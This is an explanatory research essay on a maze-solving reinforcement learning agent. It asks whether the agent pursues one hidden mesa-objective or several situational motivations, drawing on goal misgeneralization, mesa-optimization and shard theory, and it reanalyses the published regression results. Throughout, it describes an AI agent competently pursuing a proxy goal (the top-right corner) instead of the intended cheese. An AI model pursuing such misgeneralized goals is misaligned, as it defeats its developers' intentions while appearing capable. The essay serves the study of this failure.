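# One Hidden Objective or Several Situational Motivations in Maze-Solving Agents

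## The maze agent and the question it raises

The maze agent is a neural network that steers a simulated mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained it with the cheese always at or near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes and heads for the top-right corner in others. AI safety researchers study the agent because it is a small case they can inspect of a general worry that training toward one goal may produce a system that pursues another. The agent complicates that worry because it is not obvious that it pursues a single goal.

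The maze generator builds each maze from a number, called a seed, so anyone can reproduce it. In seed 59,195, the cheese is in the lower left and the mouse is only three squares above it, but the mouse goes to the top-right corner, as Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. In seed 26,307, the cheese is at the bottom, near the middle, and the mouse, controlled by the same network, goes to the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a paper from largely the same team, shows the mouse's path in four more mazes where the cheese is outside its usual region. The mouse goes to the corner in two of them and to the cheese in the other two.

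### The training

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time and occasionally receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely in similar circumstances. The maze agent is a policy network, a neural network that takes in an observation and gives a probability for each available action. The program then picks the mouse's next move at random according to those probabilities. Reward affects the network only through the training adjustments and is never an input to it. These adjustments stop when training ends, so in a test maze the mouse moves according to whatever tendencies training has left behind.

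The training distribution is the collection of situations that training draws from, along with how often each occurs. The test distribution is the collection researchers use to test the trained agent. The same generator makes the mazes for both, and only the rule for placing the cheese changes. A situation is off distribution if its kind did not occur in training, which for this agent mainly means that the cheese is far from the top-right corner.

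The generator comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates every level at random, so the supply of levels is practically endless and an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent on 100,000, which makes it unlikely that the agent memorized its routes.

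Mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and the generator surrounds smaller mazes with wall to fill a 25×25 grid. It carves the passages with Kruskal's algorithm, which opens a wall only if the squares on its two sides are not yet connected. The mazes therefore have no loops, and exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left.

Because the mazes have no loops, the paths from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner overlap at first and, in many mazes, then split at a single square, called the decision square. A cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse would make the same moves up to that square, and researchers can tell them apart by the next move. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and behavior in those mazes reveals little about what the agent is seeking.

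At each step the network receives a 64×64 color image of the whole maze, so each square is less than three pixels wide. The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million adjustable parameters in total. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across the image, so it tends to respond to a pattern, such as a piece of cheese, in much the same way wherever it appears. The final layers weigh each position separately, so they can treat the top right differently from the bottom left. The network outputs a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right and staying put.

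The network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. If the mouse is pursuing a goal, such as reaching the cheese, the network has to compute that goal again at every step because it can't store it from earlier in the maze.

Reaching the cheese brings a reward of +10 and ends the episode, and nothing else in the maze brings any reward. The training algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so cheese *t* steps away is worth 10 × 0.999^*t*, or about 9.8 at 20 steps and about 9.0 at 100. Training therefore favors shorter routes, but only mildly. The algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a second output of the network, the critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The algorithm judges each action against this estimate, but the mouse's moves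 come from the policy output, not directly from the critic.

The agent trained for 200 million steps and by the end reliably reached the cheese in its training mazes, so insufficient training does not explain its later misses.

### Cheese in the corner and cheese near the corner

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they tested it with the cheese placed at random, it went past the cheese to that corner.

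The training reward could not have prevented this. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in general terms, also using a mouse in a maze as their example. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, is also optimal for the true goal, such as reaching the cheese. When the cheese is always in the corner, every training maze is non-distinguishing. A corner-seeker and a cheese-seeker earn identical rewards, so which one training produces depends on which is easier for the network and algorithm to learn. They also prove that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. If those levels make up a share of training no larger than the shortfall from perfect performance that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere still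 counts as good enough.

Langosco and colleagues next placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right, and trained separate agents on regions of different sizes. Mini and colleagues count 15 of these networks, for regions from 1×1 to 15×15, and used the 5×5 network for most of their work. It is the agent in the two mazes above and has become the most studied of the set. Training on larger regions made the agents more likely to go to the cheese wherever it was, though they still tended to go to the top right until the region was quite large.

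When the cheese is placed within a 5×5 region instead of a fixed corner, a mouse that always went to the exact corner square would miss it in most training mazes, so the agent needs some way of finding cheese. Heading for the top right and looking for cheese on arrival would still succeed most of the time. This would not always be the best route, because neighboring squares can be far apart by path, and some training mazes must have required an early choice between two branches. The placement rule, taken literally, also allows cheese almost anywhere in mazes of 5×5 or smaller. Attraction to the top right and to cheese would thus both have helped the 5×5 network in training, where the two seldom conflicted by much, although off distribution they can conflict over the length of the maze.

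### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues introduced the maze agents as examples of goal misgeneralization. An agent trained on a reward *R* misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of *R* in an environment outside its training distribution because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward *R′*. They call *R* the intended objective and *R′* the behavioral objective.

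A loss of competence is a different failure. A mouse that ran into walls or wandered at random when the cheese moved would also earn little reward, but no one would say it had a goal. The fixed-corner mouse gets through an unfamiliar maze without trouble and ends up in the wrong place. Paul Christiano made much the same distinction in 2018, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues recount, calling the incompetent failures benign and the competent ones malign. An agent that can still carry out plans can do more damage.

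The problem doesn't come from a badly written reward, because the agent in these mazes is correctly rewarded only for reaching the cheese. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, using "goal misspecification" for cases where the goal that people give a system is a poor stand-in for what they want, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where the system learns the wrong lesson from its training data. Its example of goal misgeneralisation is another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to run to the far end of a platform game, where a coin had always been, and kept doing so after they moved the coin.

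To separate competent from incompetent failure formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path *τ* through the environment. One treats the path as the work of an agent with some reward function *R*, the other as the output of a device *d*, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it:

p_agent(*τ*) = Σ_R p(*τ* | *R*) η(*R*)

p_device(*τ*) = Σ_d p(*τ* | *d*) η(*d*)

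Here η gives the prior weight of each reward function or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In a 20×20 grid world, simulated paths to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower numbers mean a better explanation, so these paths counted as goal-directed. For paths that imitated a loss of competence, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation was better.

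The definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. The fixed-corner agent gets low reward on any reasonable reading. But the 5×5 agent still reaches the cheese in most test mazes, including most of those with a decision square, so whether its reward is low depends on the threshold chosen.

The formal test also cannot determine how many goals an agent has. It scores each path separately, and each path may have its own best-fitting reward function. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese in one maze and straight to the corner in the next looks goal-directed both times. A single reward function that values both places could explain both runs, but so could two goals and some condition that switches between them, and the test does not favor either explanation.

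### One objective, several, or something stranger

For each experiment, Langosco and colleagues propose a behavioral objective that fits, but they do not claim to know what goes on inside their networks. They allow that other objectives might fit as well, and consider it enough that a plausible proxy exists. They also state that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Such an objective is called a mesa-objective, and it may differ from the training objective.

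Alex Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, led a team that opened up the 5×5 network to see what was there. In early 2023, before the team released its results, TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to divide their confidence among three answers:

1. The network has a "single mesa objective" which it "plans" over, "in some reasonable ...".
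2. The agent has "several contextually activated goals".
3. The agent has "something else weirder ...".

The team had a stake in the outcome because it worked from shard theory, which favors the second answer. According to the theory, reward builds up many context-dependent influences on behavior. TurnTrout promised in advance to publish the findings whatever they showed.

On the first answer, the network would compare possible routes or destinations by one standard in every maze. The standard could be reaching the cheese or reaching the corner, or it could give weight to both, with the walls and distances of a particular maze determining which the mouse pursues. On the second answer, there would be no common standard. Training would have left one tendency to approach cheese and another to approach the top right, each stronger in some surroundings than in others, and the mouse would follow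 whichever was stronger. Both answers fit a mouse that takes the cheese in seed 26,307 and leaves it in seed 59,195. They differ only on which features of a maze should affect the choice, and on what should happen when someone interferes with one tendency but not the other.

The third answer covers everything else, and the 5×5 network gives some reason to take it seriously. In seed 0, the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles well below the top-right region. Turner and colleagues at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions to a two-goal picture, but later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than cheese plus corner. It is unclear how much these cases show. Turner and colleagues found the pattern in several seeds, but *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later student project on the same network, reports that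 the mouse only very rarely gets stuck in unexpected places.

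## What each description claims and predicts

The single-objective and several-influences answers both come from theories written before anyone looked inside the 5×5 network. Getting from either theory to a prediction about a mouse at a fork takes some work.

### One objective and a search for ways to achieve it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea of a hidden objective its standard form. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on the system's internal process, so good results are not enough to meet it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a way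 to do that was carried out by its designer. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" definition and acknowledged that optimization is notoriously hard to define.

Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for parameter values that score well on reward. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call its scoring criterion the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"). Its mesa-objective is the criterion it actually uses to select among its possible outputs. For the mouse, the base objective is the discounted reward for reaching cheese. A mesa-objective would be something like a score that the network computes for each possible destination and uses to pick one. No programmer chooses this score; it is whatever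 training found that worked in the training mazes. A network that runs no such search has no mesa-objective, even if its behavior looks purposeful.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, the one an ideal observer would infer from the system's behavior alone. Any behavior fits some objective, so even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective. The objectives that Langosco and colleagues proposed for their maze agents are behavioral.

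The paper has its own maze example of how a proxy can take the place of the training goal. Suppose that every door in the training mazes is red and that the agent earns 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will then score the same. Put both in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, and they part ways. More formally, if θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, the relation between the two objectives is:

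θ\* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The first expression describes training, which picks parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on O_base. The second describes a network that picks the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Because O_mesa does not appear in the first expression, training gives the same score to a right objective and a wrong one as long as both lead to the same behavior.

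Some proxies work because pursuing them produces the rewarded outcome as a side effect. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that tries to maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well until someone gives it a way to put the dust back. Heading for the top right could have been this kind of proxy for the mouse, because it brought the mouse close to the cheese in nearly every training maze.

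They also give reasons why training might produce a proxy rather than the training goal. With a proxy, the network doesn't have to work out what leads to reward in each new situation. Training also improves each parameter given the current state of the others, so computations that depend on few others tend to develop first. They therefore expect that a mesa-optimizer might pursue proxies at first and the training goal only later, if at all.

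### Whether a maze network would learn to search

A simple model in the same paper suggests when training should produce a network that searches. Suppose there are *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*) of those bits, and the rest go into tuning the network for particular situations. Each situation then receives

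(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits. One more bit of search helps in every situation at once, whereas the training effort it costs, *f*′(*x*), would have brought only *f*′(*x*)/*N* bits to each if spent on tuning. Search is worth adding for as long as *f*′(*x*) is less than *N*, so more varied environments favor more of it.

The model assumes that situations have nothing in common, but mazes have a lot in common, so the agent's 100,000 training levels make it a weaker candidate for search than the number might suggest. A habit such as ignoring short dead ends is useful in every maze. Hubinger and colleagues note that a general path-finding procedure is much shorter to describe than the turns of one long maze, which favors search if training favors compact solutions. They also say that memory makes search easier to learn because it gives a network more time to compute, but the maze network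 has no memory and must finish in a single pass through its layers. They expect mostly well-tuned heuristics when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, as they did with many models in 2019.

The theory therefore doesn't predict that the maze agent has a mesa-objective, and a network without one would not be evidence against it. It describes what an agent with a mesa-objective would be like. Even this description assumes that a system which searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged this assumption in a footnote and considered it unclear whether search was either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

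### Many influences built up by reward

Shard theory starts from how reward changes a network during training. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out the theory in a series of essays, *Shard Theory*. The most relevant to the mouse is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that the word "reward" misleads people by suggesting something the agent wants, and proposes "cognition-updater" as a more literal name. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The button press strengthens heuristics such as grabbing trash that appears near the center of the camera image, but not a desire for button presses, because no such desire influenced what the robot did.

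The mathematics of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, makes this more exact. In the simplest version, after the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, training changes the parameters by

Δθ = α *A* ∇_θ log π_θ(*a* | *s*)

where α is a small step size and *A*, the advantage, is how much better things went than the critic expected. If *A* is positive, the action becomes more likely in that situation. The same change also affects what the network does elsewhere. For an action *a*′ in another situation *s*′, the effect is approximately

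Δ log π_θ(*a*′ | *s*′) ≈ α *A* ∇_θ log π_θ(*a* | *s*) · ∇_θ log π_θ(*a*′ | *s*′)

The product of the two gradients is large when the network uses the same parameters in similar ways in both situations. A successful move toward cheese in one maze therefore makes moves toward cheese more likely in other mazes, to the extent that the network processes those mazes similarly. This is the basis for shard theory's central prediction that a learned influence should be strongest in situations similar to those where reward built it up. Similarity here depends on how the network processes the situations, which may not match a person's idea of similarity.

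In November 2022, Turner withdrew the essay's original claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, because this is not true in general. A gradient step changes whichever parameters would make the rewarded action more likely, and those may not be the ones that produced it. In the revised essay, Turner claims only that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which is still enough to support the prediction about the mouse.

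In 2023 Turner also added a note limiting the essay to methods like PPO. The scope is still disputed. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, so even the narrower version of Turner's claim covers the maze agent.

The two theories agree on a good deal. Turner, too, observes that if the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects, as in the red-door example. Neither theory predicts that a trained agent will pursue reward as such. They disagree about the form of the learned tendencies. Hubinger and colleagues describe a single criterion, while shard theory predicts a collection of "shards", learned parts of the computation that each favor some actions,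 more strongly in some situations than in others.

Turner has described how several situational motivations might work in an agent trained on mazes whose exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. One part of the network might favor moves to the right, and another might favor moves toward red things. In a maze with nothing red, the agent would competently go right. In the cheese-maze agent, the corresponding parts would be a cheese shard and a location proxy, which is the learned pull toward the top-right region. In Turner's view, such an agent could still plan, because a shard can favor an action for its expected results. But the agent would have no fixed objective that governs its plans in every situation.

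Critics have complained that shard theory uses words like "motivation" too loosely for anyone to tell what would refute it. One noted that the theory does not rule out shards that are themselves small agents with utility functions. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision and gave this as a reason for starting the maze project.

### From the theories to a fork in the maze

Two measures of distance matter for what follows. Path distance is the number of legal steps between two squares, and straight-line distance is the Euclidean distance between them, ignoring walls. The simplest single-objective agent gives the cheese a fixed value *v*_c and the corner a fixed value *v*_k, and discounts each by a factor γ for every step it has to walk. With the cheese *d*_c steps away and the corner *d*_k steps away, the agent goes for the cheese if

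*v*_c γ^(*d*_c) ≥ *v*_k γ^(*d*_k)

Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the corner is worth 8, and each step multiplies a reward's value by 0.95. If the cheese is 10 steps away and the corner is 6, the cheese's discounted value is 5.99 and the corner's is 5.88, so the mouse goes to the cheese. If the cheese is one step farther away, its discounted value falls to 5.69 and the mouse goes to the corner. The path lengths affect the choice only through their difference. The corner is worth 0.8 times as much as the cheese, and 0.95⁴ is about 0.81 while 0.95⁵ is about 0.77, so this mouse goes to the cheese only if it is at most 4 steps farther than the corner. That holds whether the distances are 10 and 6 or 44 and 40, and regardless of the straight-line distances.

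The three numbers in this model together set one limit, the number of extra steps the mouse will walk for cheese. The discount used in training was 0.999. With values of 10 for the cheese and 8 for the corner, that discount gives a limit of 223 steps, so in these mazes the mouse would almost always take the cheese. But a corner value of 9.955 with the same discount gives a limit of 4 steps again. A learned objective need not share the training discount, so different numbers can describe the same mouse. In this model, however, the limit cannot change from maze to maze. For a mouse 3 steps from the cheese and 30 from the corner to leave the cheese behind, the limit would have to be below −27, which at a discount of 0.95 means a corner worth about four times as much as the cheese. The same mouse would then have to pass up the cheese in every maze where it was not more than 27 steps nearer than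 the corner.

Because the real mouse picks its moves at random according to probabilities, the model needs a softer version before anyone can compare it with data. One natural choice makes the log-odds of taking the cheese proportional to the difference between the logarithms of the two discounted values:

log-odds = β [ln(*v*_c / *v*_k) − (*d*_c − *d*_k) ln(1/γ)]

Here β sets how decisive the mouse is. An extra step to the cheese should lower the log-odds by exactly as much as an extra step to the corner raises them. Straight-line distance should have no effect after controlling for path distance. Mini and colleagues call this the naive guess, that the network has become a classic reinforcement learning agent whose choices depend only on path distances.

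The model also predicts that the mouse won't switch targets. Before the fork, each step forward brings the mouse one step closer to both the cheese and the corner, so the difference between the two distances stays the same. After the fork, each step toward one target is a step away from the other, which strengthens the original choice. Even a mouse with no memory, choosing again at every square, would keep choosing the same target.

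Reaching the cheese ends the episode but reaching the corner does not, so a single-objective mouse that knew this could visit the corner first and then go back for the cheese. In the first example above, it would reach the corner after 6 steps and the cheese after 22. That route would be worth 5.88 for the corner plus 3.24 for the cheese, or 9.12, compared with 5.99 for going straight to the cheese. The limit of 4 steps no longer holds for this mouse, and its choice depends on both path lengths, not only the difference between them. Its choice still doesn't depend on straight-line distance.

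In the rival model, each target's weight is itself a function of the maze *m*:

log-odds = *w*_cheese(*m*) − *w*_corner(*m*)

Without limits on the two functions, this description could fit any behavior and would predict nothing. Shard theory limits them by tying the weights to the history of reward. In training, the moves toward cheese that led to reward were toward cheese near the top-right corner. Where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner, the cheese was usually near the mouse as well. The weight on cheese should therefore be high when the cheese is close to both the corner and the mouse, and should fall as mazes become less like the training mazes. Closeness could well include straight-line distance, since the network receives the maze as an image and nothing in the theory limits closeness to path distance.

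Suppose that in the worked example, cheese also loses 5 percent of its value for every square of straight-line distance between it and the corner, and that the cheese and the corner are equally far from the mouse by path. The mouse now takes cheese within 4 squares of the corner and ignores cheese 5 or more squares away, whereas the fixed-value mouse would take both. If the weight also depended on the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese, the mouse might switch targets partway, for instance when a passage took it close to cheese on the other side of a wall.

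Before the project began, Turner proposed only one behavioral experiment, a test of whether straight-line distance to the cheese matters after controlling for path distance. Mini and colleagues report that it does. This effect would count against the fixed-value model, but less clearly against single-objective agents in general. Fifteen convolutional layers may not measure long paths accurately, and a planner that misjudged them might use straight-line distance as a rough guide. Such errors would be less able to explain why the cheese's distance from the corner matters when the paths to both are short and easy to see.

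### Whether training picked a goal that maximizes reward

Turner also uses the 5×5 network to argue against a common description of training. In this description, training selects for the policies that earn the most reward, and the built-in biases of the network and algorithm only break ties among those policies. An agent then misgeneralizes because several goals tied for the most reward in training and it learned the wrong one.

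Turner accepts this account for the agent whose cheese was always in the corner, since going to the corner earned full reward. It doesn't work for the 5×5 network, because going to the top-right 5×5 region doesn't maximize training reward. The mouse still has to find the cheese once it gets there. Turner argues that if reward took strict priority, training in this setting would have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. The actual mouse often doesn't when the cheese is far away, so it cannot have learned just one goal from a set of reward-maximizing ones. Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, some of which would not maximize reward on their own.

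One commenter asked whether anyone holds the view Turner was criticizing. If leanings only broke ties, the commenter pointed out, a network that memorized its training data would nearly always win, and hardly anyone predicts that. The commenter seems right that few people hold this view on reflection. Read literally, the formula from Hubinger and colleagues does have training choose the parameters with the highest expected score. But they also explain at length in the paper that training proceeds by small local improvements and may never reach a solution that would score better. Turner was criticizing only the most confident versions of the view.

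The argument is also stronger evidence against a simple proxy than for several goals. A single objective that values both the corner and the cheese could have performed almost perfectly in training. A mouse with such an objective might go to the corner first and then to the cheese, and at a discount of 0.999, a 20-step detour would reduce its reward by only 2 percent. Training would therefore have done little to remove that objective. So the 5×5 network can't be a pure corner-seeker or a reliable cheese-seeker, but Turner's argument doesn't rule out the fixed-value model.

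### What people expected

Public answers to TurnTrout's question about the network's goals varied widely. Four respondents gave figures and also described how they expected the mouse to behave with the cheese outside its usual region.

| Expected behavior | Single mesa-objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeking wins within some distance of the cheese, and other habits, such as going to the top right, win beyond it | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
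| Heads for the top right first, and takes cheese more often in small mazes or when it is near the top right | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Goes straight to the top right, and takes cheese only if it is reasonably close to there | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Gets caught between the top right and the cheese | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Another respondent, who had already talked with the team about its results, wrote that a single mesa-objective would be surprising. Mini and colleagues later said that recent predictors had expected the network not to have a single misgeneralized goal. That is true of most of these answers, but not of the one in the last row.

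The respondents' probabilities for a single mesa-objective differ more than their expectations of how the network works. One respondent gave 0.5 percent and expected the network to learn several algorithms at once, with distance determining which one prevailed. Many people would call that several contextual goals. Another gave 80 percent, but also gave an 85 percent probability that the team would conclude that the policy combined at least two sub-policies, one that roughly pursues cheese and one that pursues the corner.

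## What the agent does where the paths part

One way to test the fixed-value model against shard theory is to record many runs and see which features of a maze predict the mouse's choice. Mini and colleagues did this for the 5×5 network. They drew 10,000 seeds at random from the first million, ran the agent once in each maze and noted whether it reached the cheese. They then discarded mazes without a decision square, where the mouse has no choice to make, and mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, where it always was in training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time. A useful predictor has to be right more often than that, since always guessing "cheese" would be equally accurate.

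### Eleven distances

After watching videos, the team suspected that the mouse was more likely to take cheese that was close to it or to the corner. Since it wasn't obvious which kind of closeness mattered, they measured the distance between five pairs of landmarks, both along the path and in a straight line. The eleventh measure was the cheese's straight-line distance from the bottom left of the 25×25 grid, which roughly indicates how close the cheese is to the top right but ignores where the corner of a particular maze lies.

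The table gives the accuracy of predictions from each measure on its own.

| Landmarks | Straight-line distance | Path distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese and top-right 5×5 region | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese and corner square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese and decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square and corner square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square and top-right 5×5 region | 70.8% | 70.8% |

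The six measures that beat the baseline are all distances from the cheese, and the agent tends to reach the cheese less often as each distance increases. The distance from the decision square to the top right has no predictive value by itself, though it may still matter in combination with other measures. The eleventh measure, based on the cheese's rough position in the image, scored 71.3 percent, so that position is not enough to predict the outcome either. The cheese's distance from the top right corner of the maze itself does predict it.

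The cheese's distance from the corner can matter because the network's final layers distinguish between positions, even though its convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere.

### Turning distances into a probability

The team made these predictions with logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It adds up the measures, each multiplied by a coefficient, to get the log-odds of the outcome, and then converts the log-odds into a probability:

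log-odds = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The fitting procedure selects the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The team added a penalty proportional to the total size of the coefficients, which pushes coefficients that contribute little toward zero. They fitted the formula to 80 percent of the mazes, scored it on the other 20 percent, and repeated this with new random splits. A prediction counts as correct if the mouse reached the cheese and *p* was above one half, or if it didn't and *p* was below one half.

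With three measures together, the average accuracy was 82.4 percent. Let *K* be the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, *P* the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and *S* the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fitted formula is

log-odds = 1.355 − 1.405*K* − 0.577*P* − 0.516*S*

These coefficients cannot apply to distances in squares. If the cheese were 10 squares from the corner, and the decision square were 6 steps from the cheese by path and 4 squares in a straight line, the log-odds would be 1.355 − 14.05 − 3.462 − 2.064, or about −18.2. The mouse would then have one chance in 80 million of reaching cheese that isn't especially far away. The inputs must have been on a different scale, and the usual method is to standardize each measure by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 means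 an average distance and 1 means a distance one standard deviation above average.

The published numbers fit that reading well. If the standardized distances follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and *P* and *S* are as closely correlated as the team found, the formula implies that the mouse reaches the cheese in about 71 percent of mazes overall. The observed rate was 71.4 percent.

On this scale, the formula is easy to use. In a maze that is average in all three respects, the log-odds are 1.355 and the mouse has a 79 percent chance of reaching the cheese. Now move the cheese one standard deviation farther from the corner and make it half a standard deviation closer to the decision square by both measures:

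1.355 − 1.405(1) − 0.577(−0.5) − 0.516(−0.5) ≈ 0.50

That gives a probability of 62 percent. Without the compensating half deviations, it would be 49 percent. If the cheese were instead one standard deviation farther away on all three measures, the probability would drop to 24 percent.

The three measures together reduce the share of wrong predictions from 28.6 percent to 17.6 percent. No formula could reduce the error rate to zero, because the mouse picks its moves at random and the team ran each maze only once. If the mouse takes the cheese in 80 percent of runs of a maze, even a perfect description of the network will predict the wrong outcome in about one run in five.

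### Which distances matter

Mini and colleagues treat this accuracy as evidence that the network pursues context-dependent goals rather than choosing between its goals at random. The accuracy does rule out random choice, but a mouse with fixed values for the cheese and the corner would be predictable too, because its choice would depend on the path distance to each. To distinguish fixed values from context-dependent goals, one has to look at which distances matter, not just how well they predict the choice.

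If the fixed-value model is right, a regression that includes both path distances should give the straight-line distances *K* and *S* coefficients of zero.

The three-measure regression is not quite this test because it omits the path distance from the decision square to the corner, and *K* could be a proxy for that distance. But then *K*'s coefficient should be positive, and it is strongly negative. The coefficient should be positive because when the cheese is far from the corner, the decision square usually is too, and a more distant corner should make the cheese more attractive.

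The team also ran a regression that supplies the missing information, although they did not present it that way. A maze has no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner must pass through the decision square. Its length is the sum of the path distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner. Including this length alongside *P* therefore controls for both distances in the fixed-value model. When the team added it, the coefficient of *K* moved further from zero, from −1.405 to −2.181, and that of *S* stayed at −0.515. This is the best statistical evidence against the fixed-value model, and most of it comes from *K*.

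Two example mazes from Mini and colleagues illustrate the same point. In the first, the cheese is near the corner, and the mouse makes a detour of four squares to get it. In the second, the cheese is far from the corner, and the mouse won't make a detour of even two squares, although the cheese is closer in a straight line (2 squares instead of about 2.8).

The fixed-value model has trouble explaining this pair. In that model, the mouse goes for the cheese only if it is at most a fixed number of steps farther away than the corner, and that number is the same in every maze. If the mouse accepts cheese 4 steps away in one maze and refuses cheese 2 steps away in the other, the corner must be more than 2 steps farther from the decision square in the first maze than in the second. But in the first maze the cheese and the decision square are both near the corner, so one would expect the corner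 to be fewer steps away there, unless the path to it were very winding. The team chose the pair to illustrate the effect, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how often it is.

A more complex objective might still do better, such as one that also values being near the top right at every step. The team suggested something like this.

The regressions have a further problem with *K*. Monte M, a member of the team, plotted how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's position relative to the corner, over 10,000 mazes with decision squares. The mouse always succeeded when the cheese was in the 5×5 region used in training, and its success fell with distance, though not linearly. Monte M noted that the plots are not direct evidence of a cause, and that small distances from the corner occur in mazes of every size while large ones occur only in large mazes.

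*K* is partly a measure of maze size, which is not among the eleven measures. In a larger maze, the mouse usually has a longer walk from the bottom left and more places to go wrong before it reaches the decision square. Maze size could therefore account for some of the apparent effect of *K*. This objection applies less to the pair of mazes, because that comparison concerns what the mouse does at one particular place.

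### The straight-line distance to the cheese

The effect of *S* is the one Turner had proposed to look for. Mini and colleagues conclude from the regressions that cheese-seeking is "perceptually activated by visual proximity to cheese." The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for an effect of *K*.

The difficulty is that cheese which is close by path is usually also close in a straight line. Across the mazes, *P* and *S* have a correlation of 0.886. A regression can separate their effects only by using the mazes in which they disagree, and there are not many of those. Statisticians express the cost as a variance inflation factor,

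VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of a measure's variation that the other measures account for. Squaring 0.886 gives 0.785, which makes the factor about 4.65, and the team's own figures for the two measures are 4.64 and 4.66. The uncertainty in each coefficient is the square root of that, or about 2.2 times what it would be if the measures were unrelated. A common rule of thumb treats anything over 4 as a warning. For *K* the factor is only 1.05, so the regression has no trouble telling its effect from the other two.

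Leaving measures out shows how much *P* and *S* overlap.

| Measures included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| *K*, *P* and *S* | 82.4% |
| *K* and *P* | 81.7% |
| *K* and *S* | 81.9% |
| *P* and *S* | 75.9% |
| *K* alone | 77.3% |

Accuracy rises by more than 4 points when either distance to the cheese is added to *K*, but by less than 1 more when the other is added too. Adding *S* after *P* improves accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes, and adding *P* after *S* improves it by 0.5 points. Based on these numbers alone, the path distance would be the more doubtful influence.

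The team repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Most of the results held up, including the ranking of the measures, but leaving out *S* no longer reduced accuracy. Mini and colleagues had reported this effect as a main result and could not explain why it had disappeared. Turner came to think that they should not have featured it so prominently. In networks trained with other cheese regions, *S* is again the least steady of the three.

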